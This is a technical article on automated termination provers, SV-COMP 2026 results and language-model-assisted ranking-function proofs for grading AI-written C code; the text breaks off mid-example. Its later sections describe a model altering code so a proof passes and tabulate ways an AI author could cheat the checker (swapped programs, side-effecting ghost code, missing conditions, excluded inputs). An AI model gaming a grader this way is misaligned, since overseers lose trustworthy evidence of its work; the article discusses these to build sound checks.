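The tool guessed ranking functions for 34 of the 38 supposedly terminating programs, but the safety checkers confirmed only eight. Its developers inspected the unconfirmed functions by hand and judged them correct. Most were simple linear functions such as k − c, so the main obstacle was checking them. Three of the four programs without a usable guess were faulty. One ran forever because its author had forgotten to increment c, and the other two lost a necessary invariant when the developers converted them from floating-point numbers to integers. The fourth program called a square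 root function that the tool did not support.

Ultimate Automizer could not handle these programs at the time. Those results are six years old, and newer tools have more methods for nonlinear arithmetic. The termination ranking in SV-COMP (2026) covers tasks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how well each tool does on nonlinear loops.

More recent evidence suggests checking is still a bottleneck. For five programs with modular or nonlinear arithmetic, Li and colleagues found that Ultimate Automizer could not confirm a language model's proposed ranking functions within a minute. With ten minutes per check, it confirmed three. A grader with a one-minute limit would have returned "unknown" for all five.

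The DynamiTe paper also reports non-termination results for an older set of quadratic programs. The tool proved four programs non-terminating that an earlier static method could not, but it failed on ten others. The causes included input read at run time, overflow and solver problems. The two approaches complement each other, so a grader could run both.

### Nonlinear loops in ordinary code

Multiplication in a loop does not always make termination hard to prove. Modular exponentiation, which many encryption programs use, multiplies large numbers at every iteration:

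```c
while (e > 0) {
    if (e % 2 == 1) r = r * b % m;
    b = b * b % m;
    e = e / 2;
}
```

Only e affects the guard, and halving a positive integer always lowers it. A prover can let r and b take any values and use e as a linear ranking function. This assumes that m is not 0, because dividing by zero is undefined behaviour.

Newton's method for integer square roots is similar:

```c
while (y < x) { x = y; y = (x + n/x) / 2; }
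```

The loop continues only while y is smaller than x, and each iteration replaces x with y, so x always decreases. If the variables are unsigned, x cannot fall below 0, so the termination proof doesn't need any facts about n/x. The slower version counts upwards with `while ((a+1)*(a+1) <= n) a = a + 1;`, and its termination proof depends on the product. According to DynamiTe, Ultimate, AProVE and SeaHorn, another verifier for C, all failed on it in 2020. The loop is triangular and weakly nonlinear, so KoAT's closed-form technique now covers it over the mathematical integers.

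Hash tables can produce much harder loops. When two keys belong in the same slot, quadratic probing looks for a free slot at increasing distances:

```c
while (table[(h + i*i) % 8] != 0) i = i + 1;
```

Square numbers leave only the remainders 0, 1 and 4 when divided by 8, so the loop checks only three of the eight slots. It runs forever if those three are full, even when the other five are empty. If the table size is an odd prime p, the probes reach (p + 1)/2 different slots, so the loop halts whenever the table is less than half full. A termination proof would need this fact from number theory and an invariant about how many slots are in use, and none of the methods above finds both.

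The table summarises what these methods can prove about each kind of loop. It does not report test runs.

| Code | Why it halts | Can current methods prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | n − i falls | yes, over the mathematical integers |
| Counting square root | n − a falls | yes, over the mathematical integers |
| Newton's square root | x falls | yes, with a linear ranking function |
| Modular exponentiation | e falls | yes, with a linear ranking function |
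| Quadratic hash probing | the probes reach a free slot | not in general |

As with `next_twin`, an author can make the last loop easy to prove by adding a limit, such as `i < 8`.

### The Collatz loop

For the Collatz loop, the obstacle is open mathematics:

```c
if (n == 0) return;
while (n != 1) {
    if (n % 2 == 0) n = n / 2;
    else            n = 3*n + 1;
}
```

The Collatz loop halves n when it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 when it is odd, stopping when n reaches 1. Starting from 27, n climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Each branch is linear, so the loop isn't strictly nonlinear, and the difficulty comes from switching between branches. If a sound prover showed that the loop terminates for every positive n over the mathematical integers, that would prove the Collatz conjecture.

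Termination can be much easier to decide with fixed-width variables. For example, if n is a 32-bit unsigned variable that starts at 1,431,655,765, which is odd, the first step computes 3n + 1, which is exactly 2³² and wraps around to 0. Halving 0 gives 0, so the loop never ends. A search for repeated states, like PROTON's, needs only three iterations to find this.

If the input is still a 32-bit number but the program stores n in a 64-bit unsigned variable, the loop halts on every input. Mathematicians have checked by computer that all of these starting values reach 1, and none exceeds 64 bits on the way. Repeating the check takes about a trillion steps, or less than 20 minutes at a billion steps per second. A grader can therefore prove termination by testing every input, while a prover that looks for a ranking function would probably return "unknown".

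## How often provers answer unknown

PROTON, which won the termination category of SV-COMP 2026, reached no verdict on about one program in ten, while AProVE, which came third, reached no verdict on about half. Both were run on the same 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 terminate and 800 do not.

### Verdicts in SV-COMP 2026

The official scores don't show how often a prover answers "unknown". On the results page of SV-COMP, PROTON has 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, Ultimate Automizer 2,616 and AProVE 2,077. A tool that always answers "unknown" scores 0, as does a tool that gives 16 correct "terminates" verdicts and 1 wrong one.

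Beyer and Strejček report how many verdicts earned points and how many were wrong. They don't separate "terminates" from "does not terminate", but the scores make it possible to work out the split. Ultimate Automizer earned points on 1,558 programs and made no errors, and its scores for the four groups of programs in the category add up to 2,521. If T is the number of correct "terminates" verdicts, at 2 points each, and N is the number of confirmed "does not terminate" verdicts, at 1 point each, then

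T + N = 1,558  and  2T + N = 2,521,

which gives T = 963 and N = 595. The same calculation works for the other two tools, after adding back the 16 points that PROTON lost for its one false alarm.

| | PROTON | Ultimate Automizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" (of 1,346) | 1,268 | 963 | 970 |
| Correct "does not terminate", witness confirmed (of 800) | 512 | 595 | 41 |
| Correct "does not terminate", witness not confirmed | 162 | 5 | 42 |
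| Wrong verdicts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No verdict | 203 | 583 | 1,093 |

The last row may include a few correct answers, because SV-COMP treats a task as unsolved if a required witness has the wrong format.

AProVE and Ultimate Automizer each returned "terminates" for about 72% of the terminating programs. Ultimate Automizer also identified 75% of the programs that run forever, while AProVE identified only 10%. One likely reason is that AProVE can use an infinite run as proof of nontermination only when its graph models the program exactly.

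The evidence an "unknown" provides therefore depends on the tool. Of the programs that AProVE left undecided, 66% run forever, compared with 37% of the whole set. For Ultimate Automizer the share is 34%, so its "unknown" was almost no evidence about whether a program halts. PROTON's share is 62%, because it left few terminating programs undecided.

### Differences between kinds of code

The ranking changes with the kind of program. The table shows the three medal winners' scores in the four groups of the termination category and in two groups that SV-COMP counts under software systems. AProVE did not run on those two.

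| Kind of code | Programs that terminate / do not | Maximum score | PROTON | Ultimate Automizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vector arithmetic | 23 / 11 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 8 |
| Control flow | 220 / 61 | 501 | 441 | 393 | 400 |
| Heap | 189 / 12 | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Other | 914 / 716 | 2,544 | 2,184 | 1,910 | 1,287 |
| Linux drivers | 42 / 173 | 257 | 37 | 201 | – |
| uthash library | 32 / 0 | 64 | 54 | 0 | – |

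Nearly all of the heap programs terminate, so the scores there mostly reflect "terminates" verdicts. AProVE must have given at least 137 of them to score 286 points, while Ultimate Automizer can have given at most 84 to score 168. Ultimate Automizer outscores AProVE on bit-vector programs, where AProVE can have given at most four correct "terminates" verdicts. Yet AProVE led the comparison from around 2016 on programs with possible signed overflow, so an old evaluation is a poor guide to how a tool's current version will perform.

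The largest reversal is between the last two rows. Most of the Linux drivers run forever, and PROTON scored only 37 points on them, although it found more infinite executions than Ultimate Automizer in the main category. On uthash, a hash table library for C, PROTON proved termination for 27 of the 32 programs and Ultimate Automizer for none. CBMC, which has to unwind every loop completely to prove termination, scored 38 points there, so many of the loops in uthash probably have small fixed bounds, which suits PROTON's method.

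SV-COMP's overall score gives each group of programs equal weight, whatever its size. It divides each group's score by its number of programs, adds up the four results and scales the sum to the size of the category, so one bit-vector program counts as much as 48 programs from the group called "Other". Ultimate Automizer finished 539 points ahead of AProVE, but its lead on the 34 bit-vector programs was worth about 663 points, so AProVE would have been ahead without that group. When choosing a prover for a grader, the score for the group that most resembles the code in question is therefore more useful than the overall score.

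### A longer time limit on small loops

In a comparison from October 2026, Li and colleagues tested the same three tools on smaller programs. They used two public collections of C programs, 358 in total, with some programs appearing in both. Each program has a single loop and is known to terminate. Each tool had 1,800 seconds per program. They also tested tools built around language models, but the table shows only the medal winners.

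| Prover | First collection (170) | Second collection (188) | Total (358) | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 148 | 163 | 311 (87%) | 139 s |
| Ultimate Automizer | 116 | 167 | 283 (79%) | 8 s |
| AProVE | 123 | 159 | 282 (79%) | 21 s |

FreqTerm, an older tool that enumerates candidate ranking functions, proved only 155 programs, although version conflicts prevented it from using two of its three solvers.

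Every program terminates, so whenever a prover finds no proof, a grader would fail to clear a program that has nothing wrong with it. Ultimate Automizer and AProVE did somewhat better on these small, single-loop programs than in SV-COMP, but PROTON did worse, at 87% instead of 94%.

A longer time limit would have produced few additional proofs. Ultimate Automizer's 283 proofs took about 2,200 seconds in total, so at most two of them took longer than 15 minutes. The same calculation gives at most six for AProVE. Raising the limit from 15 minutes to 30 therefore gained these tools very few proofs.

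### Why a prover gives up

An "unknown" can have several quite different causes.

| Cause | Example | What might produce a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Time or memory runs out | Terminator's safety check on a large driver | more resources, or a simpler program |
| The template is too weak | the loop that doubles p and triples q | a richer template or another method |
| An invariant is missing | the loop that subtracts y, if the tool overlooks that y ≥ 1 | a better invariant search, or an invariant from the author |
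| The tool does not support a feature | floating-point numbers in AProVE | another tool |
| The tool crashes | a failed internal check | a corrected version, or another tool |

A prover's message often doesn't show why it answered unknown. It may report a timeout because its templates were all too weak and it kept trying larger ones, or because it lacked an invariant and kept searching for one.

Li and colleagues describe four terminating programs whose termination AProVE, Ultimate Automizer and two other conventional tools all failed to prove. One program has the linear ranking function N − x + 4 − 4z, which the simplest template covers. AProVE timed out on it and Ultimate Automizer ran out of memory, so a weak template can't explain these failures. Another program has the three-phase ranking function (z + 1, y, x + 1), which fits the multiphase template. AProVE timed out again, and Ultimate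 Automizer crashed with an assertion error.

The other two programs have more complicated ranking functions. One is a tuple of four functions that use maxima and a case distinction. The other has two phases, and its second component is 0, 1 or 2 depending on a combination of six inequalities. Ultimate Automizer returned "unknown" for both programs. AProVE timed out on one and returned "maybe", its name for "unknown", on the other. A weak template is a plausible cause of these results, although the verdicts alone don't prove it.

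No published totals show how common each cause was in SV-COMP 2026. In *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) released a 29.5-gigabyte archive that includes the tools' output, so researchers could count the timeouts and crashes. Separating weak templates from missing invariants would take more work, because someone would have to find the missing proof.

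### A batch of 1,000 programs

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, of which 950 terminate and 50 can run forever. A sound prover checks them all and proves termination for 79% of the 950, the same rate as Ultimate Automizer on the 358 small programs. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI-written code.

The prover returns "terminates" for about 751 programs and leaves about 199 terminating programs unproved. If it disproves termination for none of the other 50, the grader has about 249 programs without a proof, and 50 of them can run forever. A missing proof therefore raises the chance that a program can run forever from 5% to about 20%. This is useful for deciding which programs to examine more closely, but a grader that rejected every unproved program would reject about four terminating programs for each one that can run forever.

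The result depends heavily on how many programs terminate. If 990 of the 1,000 do, the prover leaves about 207 unproved, and only one in 22 of those can run forever.

It also depends on how many infinite loops the prover finds. The next table applies each tool's success rates from SV-COMP 2026 to the earlier batch with 950 terminating programs, counting "does not terminate" verdicts whether or not a validator confirmed the witness.

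| Prover | Terminating programs without a verdict | Programs that can run forever without a verdict | Share of the undecided that can run forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| Ultimate Automizer | 270 | 13 | 4% |
| AProVE | 265 | 45 | 14% |

Ultimate Automizer is slightly better at finding infinite loops than at proving termination, so a program it leaves undecided would be slightly less likely to run forever than one picked at random from the batch. A grader that lowered the score for "unknown" would then mostly penalize good code.

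Success rates on AI-written code could be higher or lower than these. Many everyday loops only count through an array, which makes them easier than the puzzles in some benchmark collections. But the 79% applies to programs with one loop, and a program halts on every input only if every loop it can reach does. If a prover had a 79% chance of proving that each loop halts, independently of the others, it would succeed on only about 31% of programs with five loops. Even at 98% per loop, it would fail on about one in ten.

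Ordinary code may also call libraries that the prover has no model for, or contain patterns missing from the public benchmarks. Li and colleagues warn that their tool's results may differ on other benchmarks and on real programs. If an AI system writes most of its loops in the same style, one weakness in the prover could produce hundreds of "unknown" verdicts in a batch. The only reliable way to learn the rate is to run the prover on a sample of the code and have someone determine which of the unproved programs halt.

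### Rewriting a loop can change the verdict

Two programs can do exactly the same thing and still receive different verdicts. Take the two-phase loop again:

```c
while (x > 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }
```

It has no linear ranking function, so a prover that knows only linear functions returns "unknown". A programmer could also write it as

```c
if (x > 0) {
    while (y <= 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }
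    while (x > 0)  { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }
}
```

Over the mathematical integers, both versions go through the same values of x and y. While y is zero or negative, subtracting it can't lower x, so x stays positive throughout the first of the two new loops and the original loop would keep running too. For example, starting from x = 1 and y = −2, both versions reach x = 4 and y = 1 after three iterations and stop at x = −2 and y = 4 after six.

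The same prover can now rank each loop separately. It ranks the first with −y and the second with x, which works because y is at least 1 when the second loop starts. The verdict changes from "unknown" to "terminates", although the program's behaviour is the same.

A prover with multiphase templates can handle both versions, but its templates also have limits, and similar rewrites can affect the result there. Rewriting can also make a proof harder, as DynamiTe's developers did deliberately when they turned simple conditions such as c < k into long polynomials. In each case the verdict depends on how the loop is written as well as what it does. A grader that gives credit only for "terminates" would score the two versions differently.

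### Running several provers

Different tools fail on different programs, so a grader can run several together, called a portfolio, and use any verdict that one of them reaches. If every tool in the portfolio is sound, no two can contradict each other, and the portfolio is sound too.

An older results table on AProVE's website shows how tools complement each other. On a version of Ackermann's function that can run forever, AProVE returned "maybe" after 540 seconds, while Ultimate proved non-termination in 12 seconds. On a program that uses arrays, AProVE proved non-termination in about six seconds, while Ultimate returned "maybe" and three other tools timed out.

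In SV-COMP 2026, PROTON gave 1,268 correct "terminates" verdicts, and Ultimate Automizer gave 595 confirmed "does not terminate" verdicts. These verdicts are for different programs, so the two tools together solved at least 1,863 of the 2,146 programs, compared with 1,780 for PROTON alone. The true number is probably higher, because PROTON may have solved some non-terminating programs that Ultimate Automizer missed, and Ultimate Automizer may have solved some terminating programs that PROTON missed.

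Using more than one prover helps more when the code is more varied. On the Linux drivers and uthash together, PROTON scored 91 of 321 points and Ultimate Automizer scored 201. A grader that used Ultimate Automizer for the drivers and PROTON for uthash would have scored 255.

Adding provers helps less and less, because some programs are hard for all of them. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PROTON missed 47 of the 358 programs and the best tool built around a language model missed 25. Both missed the same 12 programs, compared with the roughly three expected if their failures had been independent.

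A portfolio also needs more computing time. A grader can limit this by running a fast tool first and passing only the undecided programs to the next one. Ultimate Automizer would be a reasonable first choice for small loops, since its successful proofs took eight seconds on average. The grader could stop it after a minute or two and start PROTON.

The more serious risk is that a portfolio inherits every member's wrong verdicts. PROTON, Ultimate Automizer and AProVE made one error between them in the 2026 termination category, so combining them would have been safe there. Some other tools were less reliable. Graves-CPA, which chooses among existing verification components for each program, scored −115 on the 34 bit-vector programs, which requires at least four wrong verdicts. If one prover returns "terminates" and another "does not terminate", the grader can detect the conflict and treat the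 program as undecided. But a portfolio is useful for the programs that only one tool decides, where no second verdict can reveal a mistake.

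## Ranking functions and verdicts supplied by language models

Even PROTON left about one SV-COMP program in ten undecided. A language model can help with these programs by stating a verdict itself or by proposing a ranking function for a sound tool to check. A wrong verdict makes the grade wrong, but a wrong ranking function only wastes time because the tool rejects it.

### Asking a model for a verdict

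Sultan and colleagues gave the 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025 to five language models. They told each model in the prompt that a wrong "terminates" carried the largest penalty and that "unknown" carried none. A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to describe the infinite execution as a graph. The researchers converted the graph into SV-COMP's older witness format and passed it to Ultimate Automizer for validation.

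Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different verdicts on the same program. Each model answered every task 20 times. The researchers computed one score from one randomly picked answer per task. For the second score, they picked ten answers per task and accepted a verdict only if the answers didn't contradict each other, ignoring "unknown" answers. The table shows both scores, averaged over 100 random draws.

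| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown", ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

The maximum score was 4,079. In that year's competition, PROTON scored 3,685, Ultimate Automizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so with voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third.

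Voting helped the weaker models most, though it can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time. Qwen3-32B rarely answered "unknown", but its answers contradicted each other on nearly a quarter of the programs, and voting turned those conflicting answers into "unknown".

Unlike the provers, the models ran on graphics processors or through commercial services, without SV-COMP's limit of 15 minutes of processor time. However, Sultan and colleagues used only one witness validator, while SV-COMP accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the models' scores may be slightly too low.

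A bigger problem for grading is that a correct "terminates" earned two points without any proof. Medley and Manolios (2026) raise this objection in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* and add that the tasks are public, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Sultan and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely, partly because models did just as well after the researchers renamed all variables and functions. But they report that result for a set of Python programs, not the SV-COMP tasks, and renaming leaves a program's structure unchanged.

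The results show that a general-purpose model can predict termination about as well as a specialised prover on public benchmarks. GPT-5's single answers were wrong or undecided on only about 2% of the programs, an estimate based on the F1 scores that Sultan and colleagues report, which combine missed cases and false alarms. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models probably do better.

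The Python programs come from *CWM* (2025), which presents an open-weight model trained partly on records of running programs. Its developers used Llama-3-70B to translate C programs with known verdicts into Python. They expected termination to be hard to judge because it is undecidable. In one published example, CWM works through several concrete inputs and concludes that the program halts on all of them. A person might form a guess this way, but like testing, it doesn't prove that the program halts on every input.

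The translation also creates a risk of wrong labels, because a loop that halts in C through wraparound can run forever in Python.

### Longer programs and threads

The models' scores fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly declared terminating averaged 13,492 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 4,422 for those it correctly declared terminating. Length may not be the cause, since longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow. But a grader that accepts the model's verdict that a program terminates would be at greatest risk of error on large programs, which people are also least likely to check by hand.

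GPT-5 also failed on about 15% of the multi-threaded programs, mostly by reporting infinite executions that do not exist. It made almost no mistakes on the programs about ordinary loops, arrays and recursion.

### Correct verdicts with invalid witnesses

When GPT-5 correctly answered "does not terminate", Ultimate Automizer confirmed its witness in only 41.4% of cases. The rate was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the other three models. Formatting errors caused few of the rejections. GPT-5 made none, so its rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs that the validator could not accept as descriptions of an infinite execution.

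A grader that used GPT-5 and required a valid witness would therefore have caught about 41% of the non-terminating programs. In SV-COMP 2026, Ultimate Automizer identified about three quarters of the non-terminating programs in a slightly different set of tasks.

Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler form of evidence, in which the model states the inputs that make the program run forever. One of their programs contains this loop:

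```c
while (y > 0) {
    if (x < 0) y = ~x;
    else       y = y - 1;
}
```

The operator `~` flips every bit, so `~x` equals −x − 1. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop stops. If x is −2, y becomes 1 and stays there. The loop runs forever exactly when x < −1 and y > 0, which is the condition CWM produced.

The researchers wrote such conditions by hand for 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two inputs, then used an SMT solver to test whether each model's condition was equivalent to the handwritten one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 87% of single attempts, compared with 80% when it had to produce a graph for the same programs. On 40 programs from the termination-nla tasks, where the conditions involve products and squares, its success rate fell to 77%.

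This test was stricter than a grader needs. Some of the answers marked wrong described only some of the inputs on which the program runs forever, but one such input is enough to prove nontermination. New code has no handwritten condition to compare with, though, so a tool would have to prove that the program runs forever on the stated inputs. For the loop above, it could do this with a recurrent set, since the stated condition still holds after every iteration.

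Models can also find witnesses that specialised tools miss. In a preliminary experiment by Medley and Manolios, GPT-5 produced a non-termination witness for a system that no entrant in the 2025 Termination Competition had solved.

### LOOPY: proposals and pruning

A language model can support the verdict "terminates" by supplying a ranking function, which is usually much easier to check than to find. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) presents LOOPY, an early tool of this kind. LOOPY prompts GPT-4 for a ranking function, then prompts it several more times for invariants that would support that function, and passes the result to Frama-C, which verifies annotated C code.

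The model's output often mixes true and false invariants. LOOPY filters them with an algorithm called Houdini, which repeatedly removes every candidate that does not hold at the start or that an iteration can break. For example, in the loop `while (x > 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }`, y starts at 1 and x is unrestricted. If the candidates are x ≥ 0, y ≤ 100 and y ≥ 1, Houdini removes x ≥ 0 because x may start negative, and y ≤ 100 because an iteration can raise y from 100 to 101. It keeps y ≥ 1, which makes x a ranking function.

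LOOPY proved termination for 133 of 281 single-loop programs when the prompt gave only the general definition of a ranking function. Adding an explanation of lexicographic functions raised this to 170, and adding one of multiphase functions raised it to 181. Ultimate Automizer proved 236 on its own, but it failed on 19 programs that LOOPY solved.

### RAINFALL step by step

Li and colleagues turned the search for a ranking function into a task that models practise far more often, which is filling gaps in code. Their tool, RAINFALL, marks four places around a loop, and the model fills them with assignments and assertions. For the same loop, with any starting values, a correct answer looks roughly like this:

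```c
int old1, old2, new1 = -y, new2 = x;               // slot 1
while (x > 0) {
    old1 = new1; old2 = new2;                      // slot 2
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
    new1 = -y; new2 = x;                           // slot 3
    assert((old1 >= 0 && old1 > new1) ||           // slot 4
           (old1 < 0 && new1 < 0 && old2 >= 0 && old2 > new2));
    assert(new2 >= 0 || !(x > 0));
}
```

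The added variables are ghost variables, which are used only in the proof and must not affect the program. They hold the values of the multiphase ranking function (−y, x) before and after each iteration. The first assertion requires −y to decrease from a non-negative value or, once −y is negative, x to decrease from a non-negative value. The last assertion requires the loop to stop if x has become negative.

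RAINFALL then checks the answer in three steps.

1. **Is the program unchanged?** RAINFALL removes the model's additions and compares the structure of the remaining code with the original. In one example, the model had replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`. The function f = x ranks the altered loop but not the original one. RAINFALL also rejects ghost assignments that call functions or change program variables.
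2. **Are the assertions complete?** The model might leave out `old2 > new2`, so that nothing requires x to fall in the second phase. A loop in which x rises forever once y is positive would then pass every assertion. RAINFALL prevents this by comparing the assertions with fixed patterns for simple, multiphase and lexicographic ranking functions.
3. **Do the assertions always hold?** RAINFALL passes the program to Ultimate Automizer, which it uses as a safety checker. If the model proposed (−y, x − 2), the checker would find that both components are −1 when x and y are both 1, although the loop can still run.

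If a check fails, the model receives its previous answer and an explanation, such as the altered line, the missing condition or the counterexample. In the example, the model then changed x − 2 to x, and the proof succeeded. RAINFALL allows up to five corrections after the initial attempt.

The structural comparison is strict enough that it would reject even a harmless rewrite of the program. Li and colleagues chose it because proving that two programs behave identically takes a lot of computation, and because models that altered the code rarely produced an equivalent program.

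### What RAINFALL proved

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 terminating programs, of which PROTON had solved 311. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 (93%): 302 at the first attempt, 19 more after one correction and 12 after further corrections. Together, RAINFALL and PROTON solved 346.

Much of the progress since LOOPY seems to come from the newer model. When Li and colleagues ran LOOPY with the same DeepSeek model on its original benchmark, with duplicates removed, it proved termination for 164 of the 188 remaining programs, or 87%, compared with 64% of the full set in 2024. They also tested a simpler version of RAINFALL, in which the model only names a ranking function and the tool writes the code and assertions. That version proved termination for 326 programs, seven fewer than the full version.

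Experiments on the first collection of 170 programs show how much the other parts contribute. The full version of RAINFALL proved 161 of them.

| Version of RAINFALL | Programs proved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no worked examples in the prompt | 140 |
| One attempt, with worked examples | 145 |
| Up to six attempts, told only that the last answer was wrong | 155 |
| Up to six attempts, with an explanation but without the last answer | 159 |
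| Full version | 161 |

Repeated attempts help most, and telling the model why it failed helps further. The three checks can't be dropped in the same way, because the tool would be unsound without them. On these programs, the checks found 3 altered programs, 16 incomplete sets of assertions and 5 false assertions.

The cost depends heavily on the model. The table gives averages per program for the same 170 programs.

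| Model | Programs proved | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 163 | $0.090 | 55 s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 161 | $0.015 | 95 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 160 | $0.287 | 94 s |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 156 | $0.039 | 457 s |
| Qwen-Plus 3.6 | 138 | $0.077 | 731 s |

At these prices, checking 1,000 similar loops would cost about $15 with DeepSeek and $287 with Claude Opus, for almost the same number of proofs. A grader could reduce the cost by using the model as the last tool in a portfolio.

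### Failures and limits

DeepSeek failed on nine of the 170 programs. Five are the programs with modular or nonlinear arithmetic on which Ultimate Automizer's one-minute checks timed out. For three others, the model proposed functions with separate cases for large ranges of integers, and even ten minutes per check was not enough. GPT-5.5 found functions for these three that the checker confirmed within a minute, so a good proposal has to be easy to check as well as correct.

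RAINFALL handles only programs with a single loop, while ordinary programs usually have several. Li and colleagues suggest reducing larger programs to single loops but did not test this.

Their analysis also ignores integer overflow, which can occur even in their own example. If y starts at −65,536 and x is positive, x climbs above 2,147,483,647 before it begins to fall. With 32-bit `int` variables, that is undefined behaviour in C, and the same happens for every lower starting value of y. A grader would have to prove separately that no overflow occurs, which it could not do for this program.

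The 358 programs are public, so DeepSeek may have seen them in training along with proofs. Li and colleagues know of no public benchmark that contains assertions in RAINFALL's format, but a model that remembered a ranking function could easily put it into that format. On the first attempt, the simpler version of RAINFALL produced 312 proofs and the full version 302, and the researchers name contamination as a possible reason. Contamination wouldn't make any of the proofs wrong, but the success rate on new code could be lower.

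### Loop bounds and a small fine-tuned model

A model can also propose an upper bound on the number of iterations instead of a ranking function. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* presents LIFT, which prompts the model for such a bound, checks it formally and returns an explanation of any failure. The bound does not have to be exact, so the model has more room for error.

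If the two-phase loop starts with x > 0, it runs for at most x + 2·|y| + 1 iterations, where x and y are the starting values. For x = 1 and y = −2, the bound is 6, which is the exact number of iterations. The bound is a single formula without phases, but it can be harder to check than the pair (−y, x). One way to check it is to add a counter to the loop and prove that the counter never exceeds the bound. That proof needs a fact involving y², for example that 2x + y² − y stays constant as the loop runs.

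LIFT's developers report proofs for 152 of 171 programs. Li and colleagues ran LIFT with DeepSeek and obtained proofs for 140 of 170, compared with 161 for RAINFALL. They also note that someone has to add code to each program by hand before LIFT can use it, which would rule out fully automatic grading.

PROTON 2.1 uses a much smaller model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama fine-tuned to suggest ranking functions. On its own, this model solved only 15 of the 358 programs, and PROTON could prove all 15 without it, so PROTON's strong results on these programs come from its other methods. A small model can run locally, but RAINFALL's results suggest that a larger general-purpose model with good prompts and feedback is far more effective.

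### Programs with several loops

Medley and Manolios studied how models perform on programs that combine several termination problems. They used ACL2s, a theorem prover that, like Lean, accepts a recursive function only with a termination proof. Models proposed measures, and ACL2s checked them.

On 42 functions from a university course and past termination competitions, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved more problems than ACL2s's built-in analysis: 93% against 63% on the competition problems, and 70% against 65% on the course problems. It solved the loop that doubles p and triples q, which no multiphase ranking function covers, by proposing a measure equivalent to 3p/q, rounded down. From p = 10 and q = 2, the measure takes the values 15, 10, 6 and 4 before the loop stops. Each iteration lowers 3p/q to 2p/q, a drop of p/q, which is greater than 1 as long as the loop runs. The model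 found this measure in only two of twenty attempts, but a single correct attempt is enough if a sound tool checks the answers.

To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also generated new problems by combining functions. The simplest combination takes an extra argument that selects one of two functions and never changes. If m₁ and m₂ are measures for the two functions, m₁ + m₂ is a measure for the combination. The model often missed this even when it could solve both parts. On seven of ten difficult combinations, it did no better than its success rates on the separate parts would predict, and often worse. Explaining in the prompt how to combine the measures made little difference.

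The best results came when ACL2s split each function into its individual loops, the model proposed a measure for each loop, and ACL2s assembled the complete proof. This approach solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis. A similar division of work might extend RAINFALL to programs with several loops, since provers such as T2 and Ultimate Automizer can already combine arguments about separate cycles.

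Medley and Manolios also found that both models did best when they saw the latest error but no history of earlier attempts. On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes got stuck trying a measure with the constant 3121, then 3122, then 3123, and so on until it ran out of space for its reasoning.

### When the author must supply the measure

All of these experiments use existing programs. If a grader instead requires an AI system to supply a measure and invariants with the new code it writes, the system can fix a missing proof by correcting the measure or changing the code.

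Unlike RAINFALL, a program's author is allowed to change the program, for example by splitting the two-phase loop in two or adding a limit to an open-ended search. For a program with several loops, the grader should request one measure per loop and use a tool to combine them, because gpt-oss-120b combined them poorly.

An author that wants a good grade also has a reason to submit a misleading proof. The checker must therefore prevent at least the following.

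| Cheat | Example | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The checked program differs from the delivered one | `x = x - y` becomes `x = x - 1` in the checked copy | deliver exactly the code that passed the check |
| The measure changes the program | a ghost assignment such as `new1 = --x` | allow only expressions that change nothing |
| A condition is missing | no assertion that the measure falls | let the grader write the assertions |
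| The proof excludes the bad inputs | the broken `gcd` with the assumption that a and b are positive | take the permitted inputs from the task |
| The measure can fall forever | 1, ½, ¼ and so on | require integer values |

Letting the grader write the assertions is the most useful of these precautions. The author then submits only a measure and any invariants, and so can't weaken the conditions that the measure has to meet. The simpler version of RAINFALL works similarly, and it proved almost as many programs as the full version.

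Assumptions about inputs need particular care. The broken `gcd` halts when both arguments are positive, so a checker would be right to accept the proof under that assumption. If the task allows zeros, the grader has to reject the assumption. Invariants are less of a problem because the checker proves them instead of assuming them.

RAINFALL's comparison with the original program also doesn't help when the author writes both the code and the proof, because there is no earlier version to compare with. An author could write `x = x - 1` from the start because it makes termination easier to prove. The proof would be valid, but the program might compute the wrong result, which only tests or a separate specification could reveal.

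## Using termination to grade AI-written code

A grader often receives ordinary C code with no measure or invariants, so it must give the code to a termination prover unchanged. The verdict also depends on which inputs the grader allows, how it assumes integers behave and how long it waits.

### One function, from task to verdict

Suppose a user asks an AI system for a C function that takes a non-negative integer and returns 1 if its binary form contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Programs use this value, the parity, to detect transmission errors. The system writes

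```c
int parity(int x) {
    int p = 0;
    while (x != 0) {
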